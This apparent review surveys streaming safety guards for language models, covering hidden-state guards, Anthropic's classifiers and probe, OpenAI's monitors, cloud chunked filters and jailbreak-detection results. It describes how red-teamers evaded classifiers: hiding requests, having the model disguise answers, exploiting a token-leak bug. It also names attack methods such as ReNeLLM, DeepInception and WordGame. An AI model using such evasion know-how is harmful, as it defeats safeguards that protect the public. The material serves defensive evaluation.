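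*NExT-Guard* calls its method training-free, but someone still has to train the autoencoder and label the conversations. The paper is inconsistent about the autoencoder, first saying it will use public ones made for ordinary models and then describing how one was trained on Qwen3Guard.

In the main tests, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 90.8 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on answers. Those results come from the hidden states of the full-response Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba had already trained to detect harm. An operator using this version would have to run Qwen3Guard beside the protected model, which makes it an external guard in practice. A native version that read layer 18 or 27 of the ordinary Qwen3-8B had an F1 of roughly 80 to 85 on each of three datasets. With layer 9, the F1 was about 20 points lower on average than with layer 18.

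Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, measure distances between hidden states instead. They pass 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through the protected model, and record the center and spread of each group at eight layers. While the model writes an answer, TrajGuard compresses each hidden state to a shorter vector z and computes its distance from both centers:

d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

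Here μ is the center of a group and Σ describes its spread, so a difference counts for less in a direction where the group varies widely. The risk at one layer is the hidden state's distance from the harmless center minus its distance from the malicious one, so it is positive when the hidden state is closer to the malicious group.

Single tokens give noisy readings, so TrajGuard averages the risk over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It feeds the result into a moving average. If this average stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text so far is safe. In the tests, the protected model was also the judge. If the judge finds the text safe, TrajGuard resets the risk and generation continues.

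The design is based on the finding that a jailbreak that is hard to detect from the prompt can become detectable as the model answers. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's hidden states often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, but they drifted toward those of malicious prompts as the model wrote its answer. Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens on average to cross the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost at once.

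TrajGuard's malicious region is built from harmful requests rather than harmful answers, because many models refuse to write the answers. The method therefore depends on the two producing similar internal states. The drift is some evidence that they do, but text can also be close to harmful requests because it shares their subject, so TrajGuard also needs the judge. Liu and colleagues report that TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate below 1.5%.

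### PGuard's layer gate

Alibaba's PGuard combines several of these ideas in one trained guard. It reads three layers of the protected model. The choice of layers is fixed after training, but like ADTGuard, PGuard can weight them differently at different tokens.

To choose the layers, the team first trains the gate on a larger set of candidates and looks at which ones it weights most. For Qwen3.5-9B, the result was layers 20, 24 and 28. *PGuard* defines the gate as follows, with hₜ,ᵢ for the hidden state of layer i at token t:

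score: sₜ,ᵢ = w · hₜ,ᵢ

weight: gₜ,ᵢ = exp(sₜ,ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜ,ⱼ)

mixture: xₜ = Σᵢ gₜ,ᵢ hₜ,ᵢ

The gate's only learned parameter is the vector w. The dot product of w with a layer's hidden state gives that layer's score, and the second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the three layers score 1, 2 and 0 at some token, their weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so xₜ comes mostly from the middle layer. The weights change from token to token because the hidden states do.

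### PGuard with and without memory

PGuard has three versions, which differ in what they do with the mixture xₜ. The stateless version shrinks xₜ to a shorter vector and classifies it. It keeps nothing for the next token, so it has no record of the evidence in earlier hidden states. It still has some information about the earlier text, because the protected model has already worked that text into its current hidden states.

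The moving-average version keeps such a record for each layer it reads:

mₜ = α hₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁, where α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

At each token, PGuard multiplies a running average of the hidden states by 1 − α and adds the new hidden state with weight α. The constant λ sets how many tokens the average effectively covers. PGuard keeps several of these averages with different values of λ, so some cover a short span of tokens and others a longer one.

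The next table replaces the vectors with a single invented number, which is 1 when a token's hidden state contains evidence of harm and 0 when it doesn't. The fast average has α = 0.4 (λ ≈ 2) and the slow one has α = 0.1 (λ ≈ 9.5). Both start at 0.

| Token | Evidence | Fast average | Slow average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just" | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "slash" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "his" | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
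| "tires" | 1 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| "Good" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| "luck" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "!" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At "tires", the fast average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.54. This is higher than at "slash", although both tokens count as the same evidence, because the average still includes part of the earlier evidence. In a harmless answer about how to kill a Python process, "kill" might also count as 1, but with no further evidence, the fast average would peak at 0.40 and fade. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two answers, while a guard that used only the current token could not. By the last token, the slow average is higher than the fast one because it decays more slowly.

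TrajGuard computes a risk score and then applies a moving average to it, much as in this example. PGuard averages the hidden states first and interprets them afterward. It mixes each average across the three layers using the gate's current weights, then combines the averages with xₜ using attention, the operation by which language models weigh earlier text. The current token therefore helps determine how much weight the short and long memories get.

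The recurrent version replaces the fixed α with a gate that the guard computes at every token:

cₜ = (1 − uₜ) cₜ₋₁ + uₜ ĉₜ

This is Kelp's update with different notation, and PGuard also starts the memory from a summary of the prompt. When uₜ is close to 0, the guard keeps its memory intact and so ignores an uninformative token, which a moving average can't do. The classifier receives the memory plus a term for the current token, so strong new evidence affects the classification immediately.

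### Segment-level labels

To avoid labeling every token, the PGuard team divides each training text into segments, labels each segment, and applies that label only to selected tokens near the segment's end.

If each sentence of "Talk to him first. If that fails, slash his tires." were one segment, the second would be labeled harmful. Training would apply that label around "tires" and leave "If that fails" with no target. FineHarm would mark "fails" as harmful, and Kelp's rule would put this short answer's opening and ending under conflicting labels. Segment labels avoid both problems, but the guard can't learn from them exactly which token makes the answer harmful.

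The guard has nine classifiers, one for each group of harm categories. Training it doesn't change the protected model's weights. The team used 228,592 labeled text samples and another 98,247 samples with images. Of the text samples, 157,497 came from Alibaba's in-house data.

### How much does the memory help?

The table gives PGuard's average F1 on six sets of prompts and eight sets of answers.

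| Protected model | Text | Stateless | Moving-average | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompts | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers | 81.5 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompts | 82.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Answers | 79.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 |

The versions with memory scored 3.0 to 6.5 points higher than the stateless one on answers, but only 0.3 to 1.4 points higher on prompts. This makes sense because the guard can judge a prompt once, at its end, while an answer gives it many chances to raise a false alarm or lose track of earlier evidence.

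Memory also made the scores steadier. With moving averages, about 93% of the S-Eval samples that PGuard flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the stateless versions.

Results on other material were less consistent. With Qwen3.5-9B, the stateless version did best on cyberattack and CBRN prompts, 4.4 points ahead of the recurrent version and 6.0 ahead of the moving-average one. With the largest protected model (122 billion parameters), the recurrent version scored 5.3 points below the stateless one on prompts with images.

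PGuard wasn't much better at judging text answers when it protected a larger model, either. The recurrent version's F1 was 86.0 with the 9-billion-parameter model, 86.3 with a 35-billion-parameter one and 85.7 with the largest. The best of these scores are close to those of the stronger external guards in the team's tests.

### Moving a guard to another model

The next table shows which models each team used and what an operator would have to redo for a new one.

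| Guard | Models whose hidden states it read | Work needed for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | Nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Intern families | Train the guard |
| NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard and Qwen3-8B | Find or train an autoencoder, select features, set the threshold |
| TrajGuard | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | Choose layers, measure both groups of instructions, set the threshold |
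| ADTGuard | Base versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B | Train the guard |
| PGuard | Four Qwen models with 8 to 122 billion parameters | Choose layers, train the guard, set the thresholds |

According to the PGuard paper, the guard needs new layers and new training for each new model, even one from the same family. The thresholds don't carry over either. For prompts about drug crimes, the stateless version's threshold was 36% with Qwen3-8B, 25% with Qwen3.5-9B, 64% with the 35-billion-parameter model and 84% with the largest. Since Alibaba makes all four models, the results don't show how well the method works on another company's model.

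A guard trained for one model can't be used on another, but refitting a small guard needn't take long. Training Kelp for Qwen3-8B on 9,000 examples took about an hour. Collecting labeled answers from each new model is slower, so the Kelp team tested whether answers from other models would work. They ran those answers through the model to be protected and trained the guard on the resulting hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, answers from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, while answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse. Mixing answers from several models narrowed the gap.

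With NExT-Guard, an operator who has only fine-tuned a model may be able to keep the same autoencoder. The paper relies on earlier research which found that an autoencoder's features stay stable across versions of a model. If this holds, the operator would mainly need to check the selected features and the threshold.

An external guard such as HaloGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream reads text, so it doesn't need this refitting. It can guard a closed model, and the operator can replace either model without retraining the other, although a new model's writing style may affect accuracy. It also classifies text independently of the protected model, whereas a native guard may miss a harm that the protected model doesn't recognize.

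Native guards aren't accurate enough to be the clear choice over external ones. Wei and colleagues made a fairer comparison than most by fine-tuning four external guards on the same data as ADTGuard. ADTGuard had the best streaming F1 on four of five datasets, but on three of those it led Qwen3Guard-Stream by less than a point, and on the fifth it trailed by 4.4 points. A company that runs one large model for many users can spread the cost of refitting a native guard over a lot of traffic, but an operator who often switches models will usually be better off with an external guard.

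## What do AI companies run in their own products?

A company that trains its own model can attach both native and external guards to it. Anthropic does this with its Claude models, and OpenAI's newest safeguards reportedly use a similar combination. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA offer more general tools, which check an answer in chunks.

### Anthropic's written rules and token scores

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which was designed specifically to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The system focuses mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team reasoned that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need many correct answers in a row, so an attack that works only occasionally is much less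 useful.

The "constitution" is a list of written rules about which subjects the system should permit or block. In the rules on chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't. Anthropic turns the rules into training data in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on all the listed subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
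2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The team varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless prompts and answers to keep false alarms down.

If a new danger comes up, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate the data again.

The system has two classifiers, both language models with further training. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and gives a score at every token, and the system stops the answer once a score passes a threshold. Training compares each token's score pₜ with one label y for the whole answer:

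L = Σₜ CE(y, pₜ) + λ L_next

CE is the cross-entropy, as in StreamGuard's loss, and L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the team keeps to discourage overfitting. This method uses the whole-answer labeling that Kavumba and colleagues criticize. But if the same opening occurs in harmful and harmless answers, the score that minimizes the loss for that opening is the share of those answers that are harmful. The classifier therefore learns to forecast whether an answer will be harmful, much as StreamGuard does, but without rollouts.

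The team also made training resemble actual use, in which the system can't take back a decision to stop. Let qₜ be the classifier's own probability at token t. The score in the loss is

pₜ = (1 − ω) qₜ + ω max(q₁, …, qₜ)

During training, ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. Suppose a harmless answer has 300 tokens and the classifier wrongly gives token 20 a high score. This counts as one error when ω is 0, but as 281 errors when ω is 1, because the high score carries over to every later token. The much larger penalty trains the classifier to avoid isolated spikes. Starting with ω at 1 would make training unstable, because only the token with the highest score so far would affect the weights.

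### The 2025 red-teaming exercise

Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programs, and about 183 actively participated. They had to get the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

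An automated grader scored each answer for detail and counted it as a success if it earned at least half as many points as answers from a model with no safety training. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. With full detail required, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

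One report of an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be the result of a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the bug, because the classifier worked correctly.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use in a product. The exercise showed that a very strict guard can resist determined attackers for a long time, but it gave little evidence about how well a guard that customers would tolerate would do.

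The team also replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts with different defences in place. The attack success rate was about 14% for a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The streaming output classifier reduced the rate by less than the input classifier did, but it was added second, when fewer attacks were left to stop. Sharma and colleagues don't give a result for the output classifier on its own.

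The team trained a more practical version of the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with rules about chemical weapons only. Jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and the increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

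Nobody red-teamed this version for the paper. The paper's abstract mentions both the low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of human attacks, but they apply to different systems.

### How attackers got past the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did get past a version with practical settings in later tests at Anthropic. That version's thresholds corresponded to refusing 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Red-teamers sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk attacks, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

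This is consistent with the 2025 result because the earlier prototype was much stricter. It suggests that Anthropic gave up some protection to make the system usable.

The attackers either hid the request from the input classifier or had the model disguise its answer. The output classifier checked the answer without the prompt, so a disguised answer could pass as harmless. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this drop, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

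Anthropic responded by redesigning the system. A single "exchange classifier" now reads the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Anthropic used its input classifier on the whole exchange, without special training. Red-teamers found two high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

This design took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, so the team put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the larger one. False alarms at the first stage don't matter much because they only lead to a second check.

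### Anthropic's probe

The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, a native guard about as simple as HaloGuard's classifier. At each token, the probe computes a single score, zₜ, from the hidden states of all the protected model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

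The probe's training data also has only one label per exchange. The team noticed that an ordinary loss would handle shared openings badly: if one exchange turns harmful and another with the same opening doesn't, the best score for the opening is 50%, even though the opening itself is harmless. The probe's loss avoids this with two changes. It averages the scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and it then weights each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

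wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

L = Σₜ wₜ CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

The function σ turns a score into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes about 95%. Suppose three positions in an exchange have averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, which give them weights of about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.07, because the low scores at the start get little weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.06, and training would push up the scores for the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, nearly all of it from the false alarm at the end.

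This is a neat way to do without Qwen3Guard-Stream's rollouts, although it doesn't make the probe learn exactly where the harm begins.

On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe beat the smaller external classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights for these averages using the same test data, so the gain may be a little smaller in practice.

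In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier can cancel the probe's alarm. It can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate, and FreoStream's verifier has the same limitation. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the probe to escalate exchanges very readily. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

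### How much better is the new system?

The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the old pair of classifiers, not to the protected model.

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Attacks per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
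| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is that the new system uses less compute. If the old pair used about as much as the 2025 classifiers (roughly a quarter of the model's own compute), the new system would add less than 1% to the model's compute.

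The paper makes the drop in refusals look larger than it was. It compares 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for different classifiers with different rules. In the paper's own comparison, the old pair refused 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, while the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. It includes all flags, correct or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

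The evidence on attacks is weaker than the number of queries suggests because there were only a handful of successes. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had 8 successes in 993,000 queries, where the old rate predicts about 19. That is decent evidence that reading the answer with its prompt helps, even allowing for changes in the questions and bounties over that time. It is still unclear whether the final version is safer than the two before it.

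### OpenAI's monitors

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological and chemical risks with its o3 and o4-mini models. The monitor is a reasoning model that looks for dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, it was a precaution, because neither model had reached "High", the level of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks* gives the monitor's success rate in OpenAI's tests as 98.7%. This is roughly a recall figure for prompts, and does not measure how many harmless questions the monitor would block. OpenAI acknowledged that blocked users might try again with new prompts, and said it would also keep relying on human monitoring.

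OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that run in all products with its most advanced models. If an answer looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with a human review if needed. OpenAI may also suspend the account, so someone who probes the monitor for weaknesses risks losing access, which doesn't happen in a benchmark test.

The GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 are a different case from o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The security company NeuralTrust, in a blog post about the card, describes two kinds of real-time check:

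- **A monitor with two stages** covers every conversation. A fast classifier flags biological or cybersecurity content, and a reasoning model then judges it.
- **Activation classifiers** read the hidden states of the two larger models during generation. If they detect signs of coming harm, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it or go on.

The pause limits what a user can read while the second check runs, at the price of a visible delay for some harmless answers.

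Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fast classifier checks for a topic, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter should be harder to evade, because the attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent, but it also sends many ordinary biology questions to the slower model.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three. Without safeguards, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous biological information in its answers. SecureBio then tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a fixed set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. BioTIER tests the model and its monitors together, so its results don't show which of them caused a refusal.

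OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the updated models in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Its newest card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, is from September 2026. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. This claim is about the model's own answers and doesn't include recall for the monitors. *Path to Astra* mentions monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, as well as added protections against misuse.

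### Filters that check in chunks

The cloud providers aim to do less about jailbreaks but disclose much more about what happens on the user's screen. Microsoft's *Content filtering* says that Azure's filter for answers checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. Jailbreak detection is a separate, optional classifier for the user's prompts. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists similar categories, plus insults, misconduct and prompt attacks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that lets the operator choose the checker. One of NVIDIA's examples uses its own 8-billion-parameter safety model.

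| Service | Default for streamed answers | Other mode | What a user can see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Holds each chunk until it passes | Shows tokens at once and checks in the background | Default: only chunks that passed. Other mode: harmful text, with a signal within about 1,000 characters |
| Bedrock | Holds one or more chunks until they pass | Shows chunks at once and checks in the background | Default: only chunks that passed. Other mode: harmful chunks until the scan finishes |
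| NeMo | Shows each chunk of 200 tokens, then checks it | Checks each chunk first | Default: the entire harmful chunk. Other mode: only chunks that passed |

The 1,000 characters in Azure's background mode, which Microsoft calls the Asynchronous Filter, are around 170 English words, enough for a short recipe or a set of instructions. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends this mode for uses such as internal tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It also advises developers to remove text from the screen when a late signal arrives, though the user may already have read or copied it. Microsoft used to restrict the Asynchronous Filter to approved customers but now offers it to everyone.

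In 2024, Microsoft warned that if Azure's filter was down or too slow, the request would still complete unfiltered, with an error message in the returned data. A developer who didn't check for that message wouldn't know the text hadn't been filtered.

Amazon's documentation sets no limit like Azure's 1,000 characters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says only that inappropriate text may appear until the scan is complete, and that the service then blocks later chunks. It says the default mode has "better accuracy" because the guardrail scans every chunk before the user sees it. This advantage is in timing, and doesn't mean the classifier makes fewer mistakes. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, which is shorter than a typical sentence.

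Unlike the other two, NeMo shows text to the user before checking it by default, once an operator has turned on streaming checks. If the check fails, the user has already received the tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. An operator can change this default with the `stream_first` setting.

NeMo's checker reads each new chunk of the answer along with the last 50 tokens of the previous one. For a 1,000-token answer, it processes 1,200 tokens over five checks, compared with 3,000 if it reread the answer so far each time. But it may miss harm that depends on something the model wrote several hundred tokens earlier. Anthropic built its exchange classifier because attackers exploited a similar lack of context.

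These guides explain how much unchecked text a user might see, but they give no recall or false-positive rate for any of the streaming modes. Microsoft names eight languages in which it trained and tested its main filters and tells customers to do their own testing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that records what the guardrail would have done, so customers can look for mistakes.

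### Fixed prompt lists and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of jailbreaks takes few resources to run and lets researchers compare guards on equal terms. But real attackers rewrite their prompts when a guard blocks them, and a fixed list doesn't test for that. If OpenAI's 98.7% score meant that each new wording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 wordings would succeed at least once about 48% of the time. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might ban the account first, but a guard can score high on a list and still protect poorly against a patient attacker.

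Old attacks can also make poor test prompts. When Sharma and colleagues replayed their red-teamers' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. The participants had softened their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that most no longer drew out the harmful details. A guard tested on such prompts gets a low attack success rate partly because the attacks are weak. This problem affects the 1.4% for Anthropic's probe less than it might, because the team used language models to grade the answers and exclude refusals. But those attackers were also working against other defences and had never encountered the probe.

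Red-teaming deals with this by letting people learn from each failure. In 2025 the participants knew how Anthropic's system was built, and for most of the program they could resubmit a report after hearing which answers had passed. But the results depend heavily on who takes part and how they are paid. Participants were paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak. In several of the best reports, participants exploited the grader with very long answers that earned points but were of little practical help.

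The rate of successful attacks per thousand queries can also mislead, because many low-effort attempts lower it without making the guard any better. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and made about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that they automated some of the work. Hours per successful attack are a more useful measure for a defender. The only high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, and it failed on at least one of the eight questions.

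The choice of attackers can strongly affect test results. Participants in the bounty program sent 569,000 queries to the version with two external classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but concede that no defence is perfectly robust. Among other further work, they suggest training the model itself to resist requests to disguise its answers.

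## How many jailbreaks do streaming guards catch in published tests?

In published tests, streaming guards catch between about half and nearly all jailbreaks, depending on the attack. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which several rival teams have used as a baseline, flagged at least two thirds of the jailbreak prompts in one hard set. When its smallest version read GPT-4o's answers, it stopped over 90% of the successful attacks of one kind but at most 64% of another. These tests all use fixed lists of attacks, so they don't measure how well the guards would do against people who adapt their attacks.

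### Detecting jailbreaks from the prompt

*PGuard* has the widest comparison on prompts, testing eight rival guards and six versions of PGuard on StrongREJECT and the jailbreak subset of S-Eval. All the guards, including the streaming ones, read the complete prompt before judging it, so the test involves no streaming. The next table gives the main results, and its last column is calculated from the S-Eval scores.

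| Guard | Reads | F1, StrongREJECT | F1, S-Eval jailbreaks | Lowest possible recall, S-Eval jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | Text | 1.000 | 0.944 | 89% |
| PGuard, moving-average | States of Qwen3-8B | 0.995 | 0.896 | 81% |
| PGuard, recurrent | States of Qwen3-8B | 0.984 | 0.876 | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-response (8 billion) | Text | 0.998 | 0.858 | 75% |
| PGuard, stateless | States of Qwen3-8B | 0.990 | 0.821 | 70% |
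| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | Text | 0.997 | 0.804 | 67% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | Text | 0.995 | 0.785 | 65% |
| NExT-Guard | States of Qwen3-8B | 0.990 | 0.771 | 63% |
| SIREN | States of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.396 | 25% |
| GradSafe | Gradients of Llama-2-7B | 0.995 | 0.383 | 24% |

*PGuard* doesn't state how many prompts either set contains or how many of them are safe, so the F1 scores can't be converted exactly into detection rates. They do set a minimum. For a given F1, recall is lowest if there were no false alarms, because misses must then account for the whole shortfall. Precision is then 1, and turning the F1 formula around gives

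recall = F1 / (2 − F1).

If the subset contains only harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard-Stream's score of 0.804 means it caught 0.804 / 1.196, or 67%, of them. If the subset also contains safe prompts, some of the shortfall may come from false alarms, in which case the guard caught more than 67% of the harmful ones.

StrongREJECT is too easy to separate the guards. Even the lowest score, SIREN's 0.970, means it caught at least 94% of the harmful prompts. The test may not include jailbreaks at all, because StrongREJECT is a list of forbidden requests to which testers usually add jailbreaks, and *PGuard* doesn't mention adding any. GradSafe, which looks for signs of danger in how a prompt would change the model's weights, scored 0.995 on StrongREJECT but 0.383 on S-Eval's jailbreaks. A guard that recognizes plain requests but not disguised ones would produce this pattern.

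The average of the two sets, which the paper uses to rank the guards, is therefore misleading. Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 0.901 and PGuard's best version 0.946, a difference of 4.5 points, but on S-Eval's jailbreaks alone the difference is 9.2 points. SIREN averages 0.683 even though it may have missed three quarters of the S-Eval jailbreaks.

On these jailbreak prompts, PGuard's versions with memory scored higher than its stateless version, by 5.5 and 7.5 points with Qwen3-8B and by 3.0 and 3.5 points with Qwen3.5-9B. On ordinary prompt sets, memory added at most 1.4 points. The stateless version classifies a prompt from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, while the recurrent version first combines information from all the prompt's tokens. This could help when a jailbreak hides a request in a long text, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

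The stateless version also seems to do better with a larger protected model. Its average over the two sets rose from 0.906 with Qwen3-8B to 0.950 with the 122-billion-parameter model. Because the maximum score on StrongREJECT is 1, its score on S-Eval's jailbreaks must have risen from 0.821 to at least 0.900. By the same reasoning, the moving-average version scored at least 0.914 on S-Eval's jailbreaks with the 35-billion-parameter model. Scores for the versions with memory changed less between models and did not always improve.

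The two leading guards may have an advantage on this set. At least four people worked on all three of S-Eval, YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard, and most of PGuard's text training data came from inside Alibaba. Even if they kept the test prompts out of the training data, they probably built the guards and the test around similar ideas of what a jailbreak looks like and which requests are harmful. The PGuard team also found no official settings for NExT-Guard, so they set its threshold themselves, and a different choice might have given a different score.

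### Detecting jailbreaks from the answer

Wang and colleagues tested guards on the answers that jailbreaks produce. They applied published attack methods to AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and collected answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. After removing plain refusals, they ran each guard on the remaining answers and had GPT-5 judge whether the resulting output contained harmful content that someone could act on. If a guard blocked an answer at any point, the attack counted as a failure, however much harmful text came before the block.

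The paper gives results for four attack methods. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it in a scenario, DeepInception uses layers of fiction, EquaCode uses equations and code, and WordGame turns the request into a word puzzle. The paper describes two more methods as part of its evaluation but gives no results for them.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with three streaming guards. A lower ASR is better. The fourth column gives the highest ASR that any of the paper's guards allowed on the same set.

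| Protected model | Attack set | Answers | Highest ASR with any guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | FreoStream, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ReNeLLM | 505 | 81.19% | 11.49% | 22.01% | 10.10% |
| GPT-4o | EquaCode | 520 | 42.69% | 4.03% | 24.88% | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | DeepInception | 166 | 34.30% | 16.87% | 13.87% | 10.24% |
| GPT-4o | WordGame | 157 | 73.25% | 36.31% | 35.03% | 27.39% |
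| GPT-4o | Average | | | 17.18% | 23.95% | 12.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ReNeLLM | 423 | 82.03% | 4.25% | 10.93% | 4.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | EquaCode | 483 | 46.38% | 1.65% | 30.03% | 1.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepInception | 166 | 31.33% | 15.06% | 10.84% | 10.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | WordGame | 394 | 87.31% | 13.45% | 11.93% | 9.90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Average | | | 8.60% | 15.93% | 6.35% |

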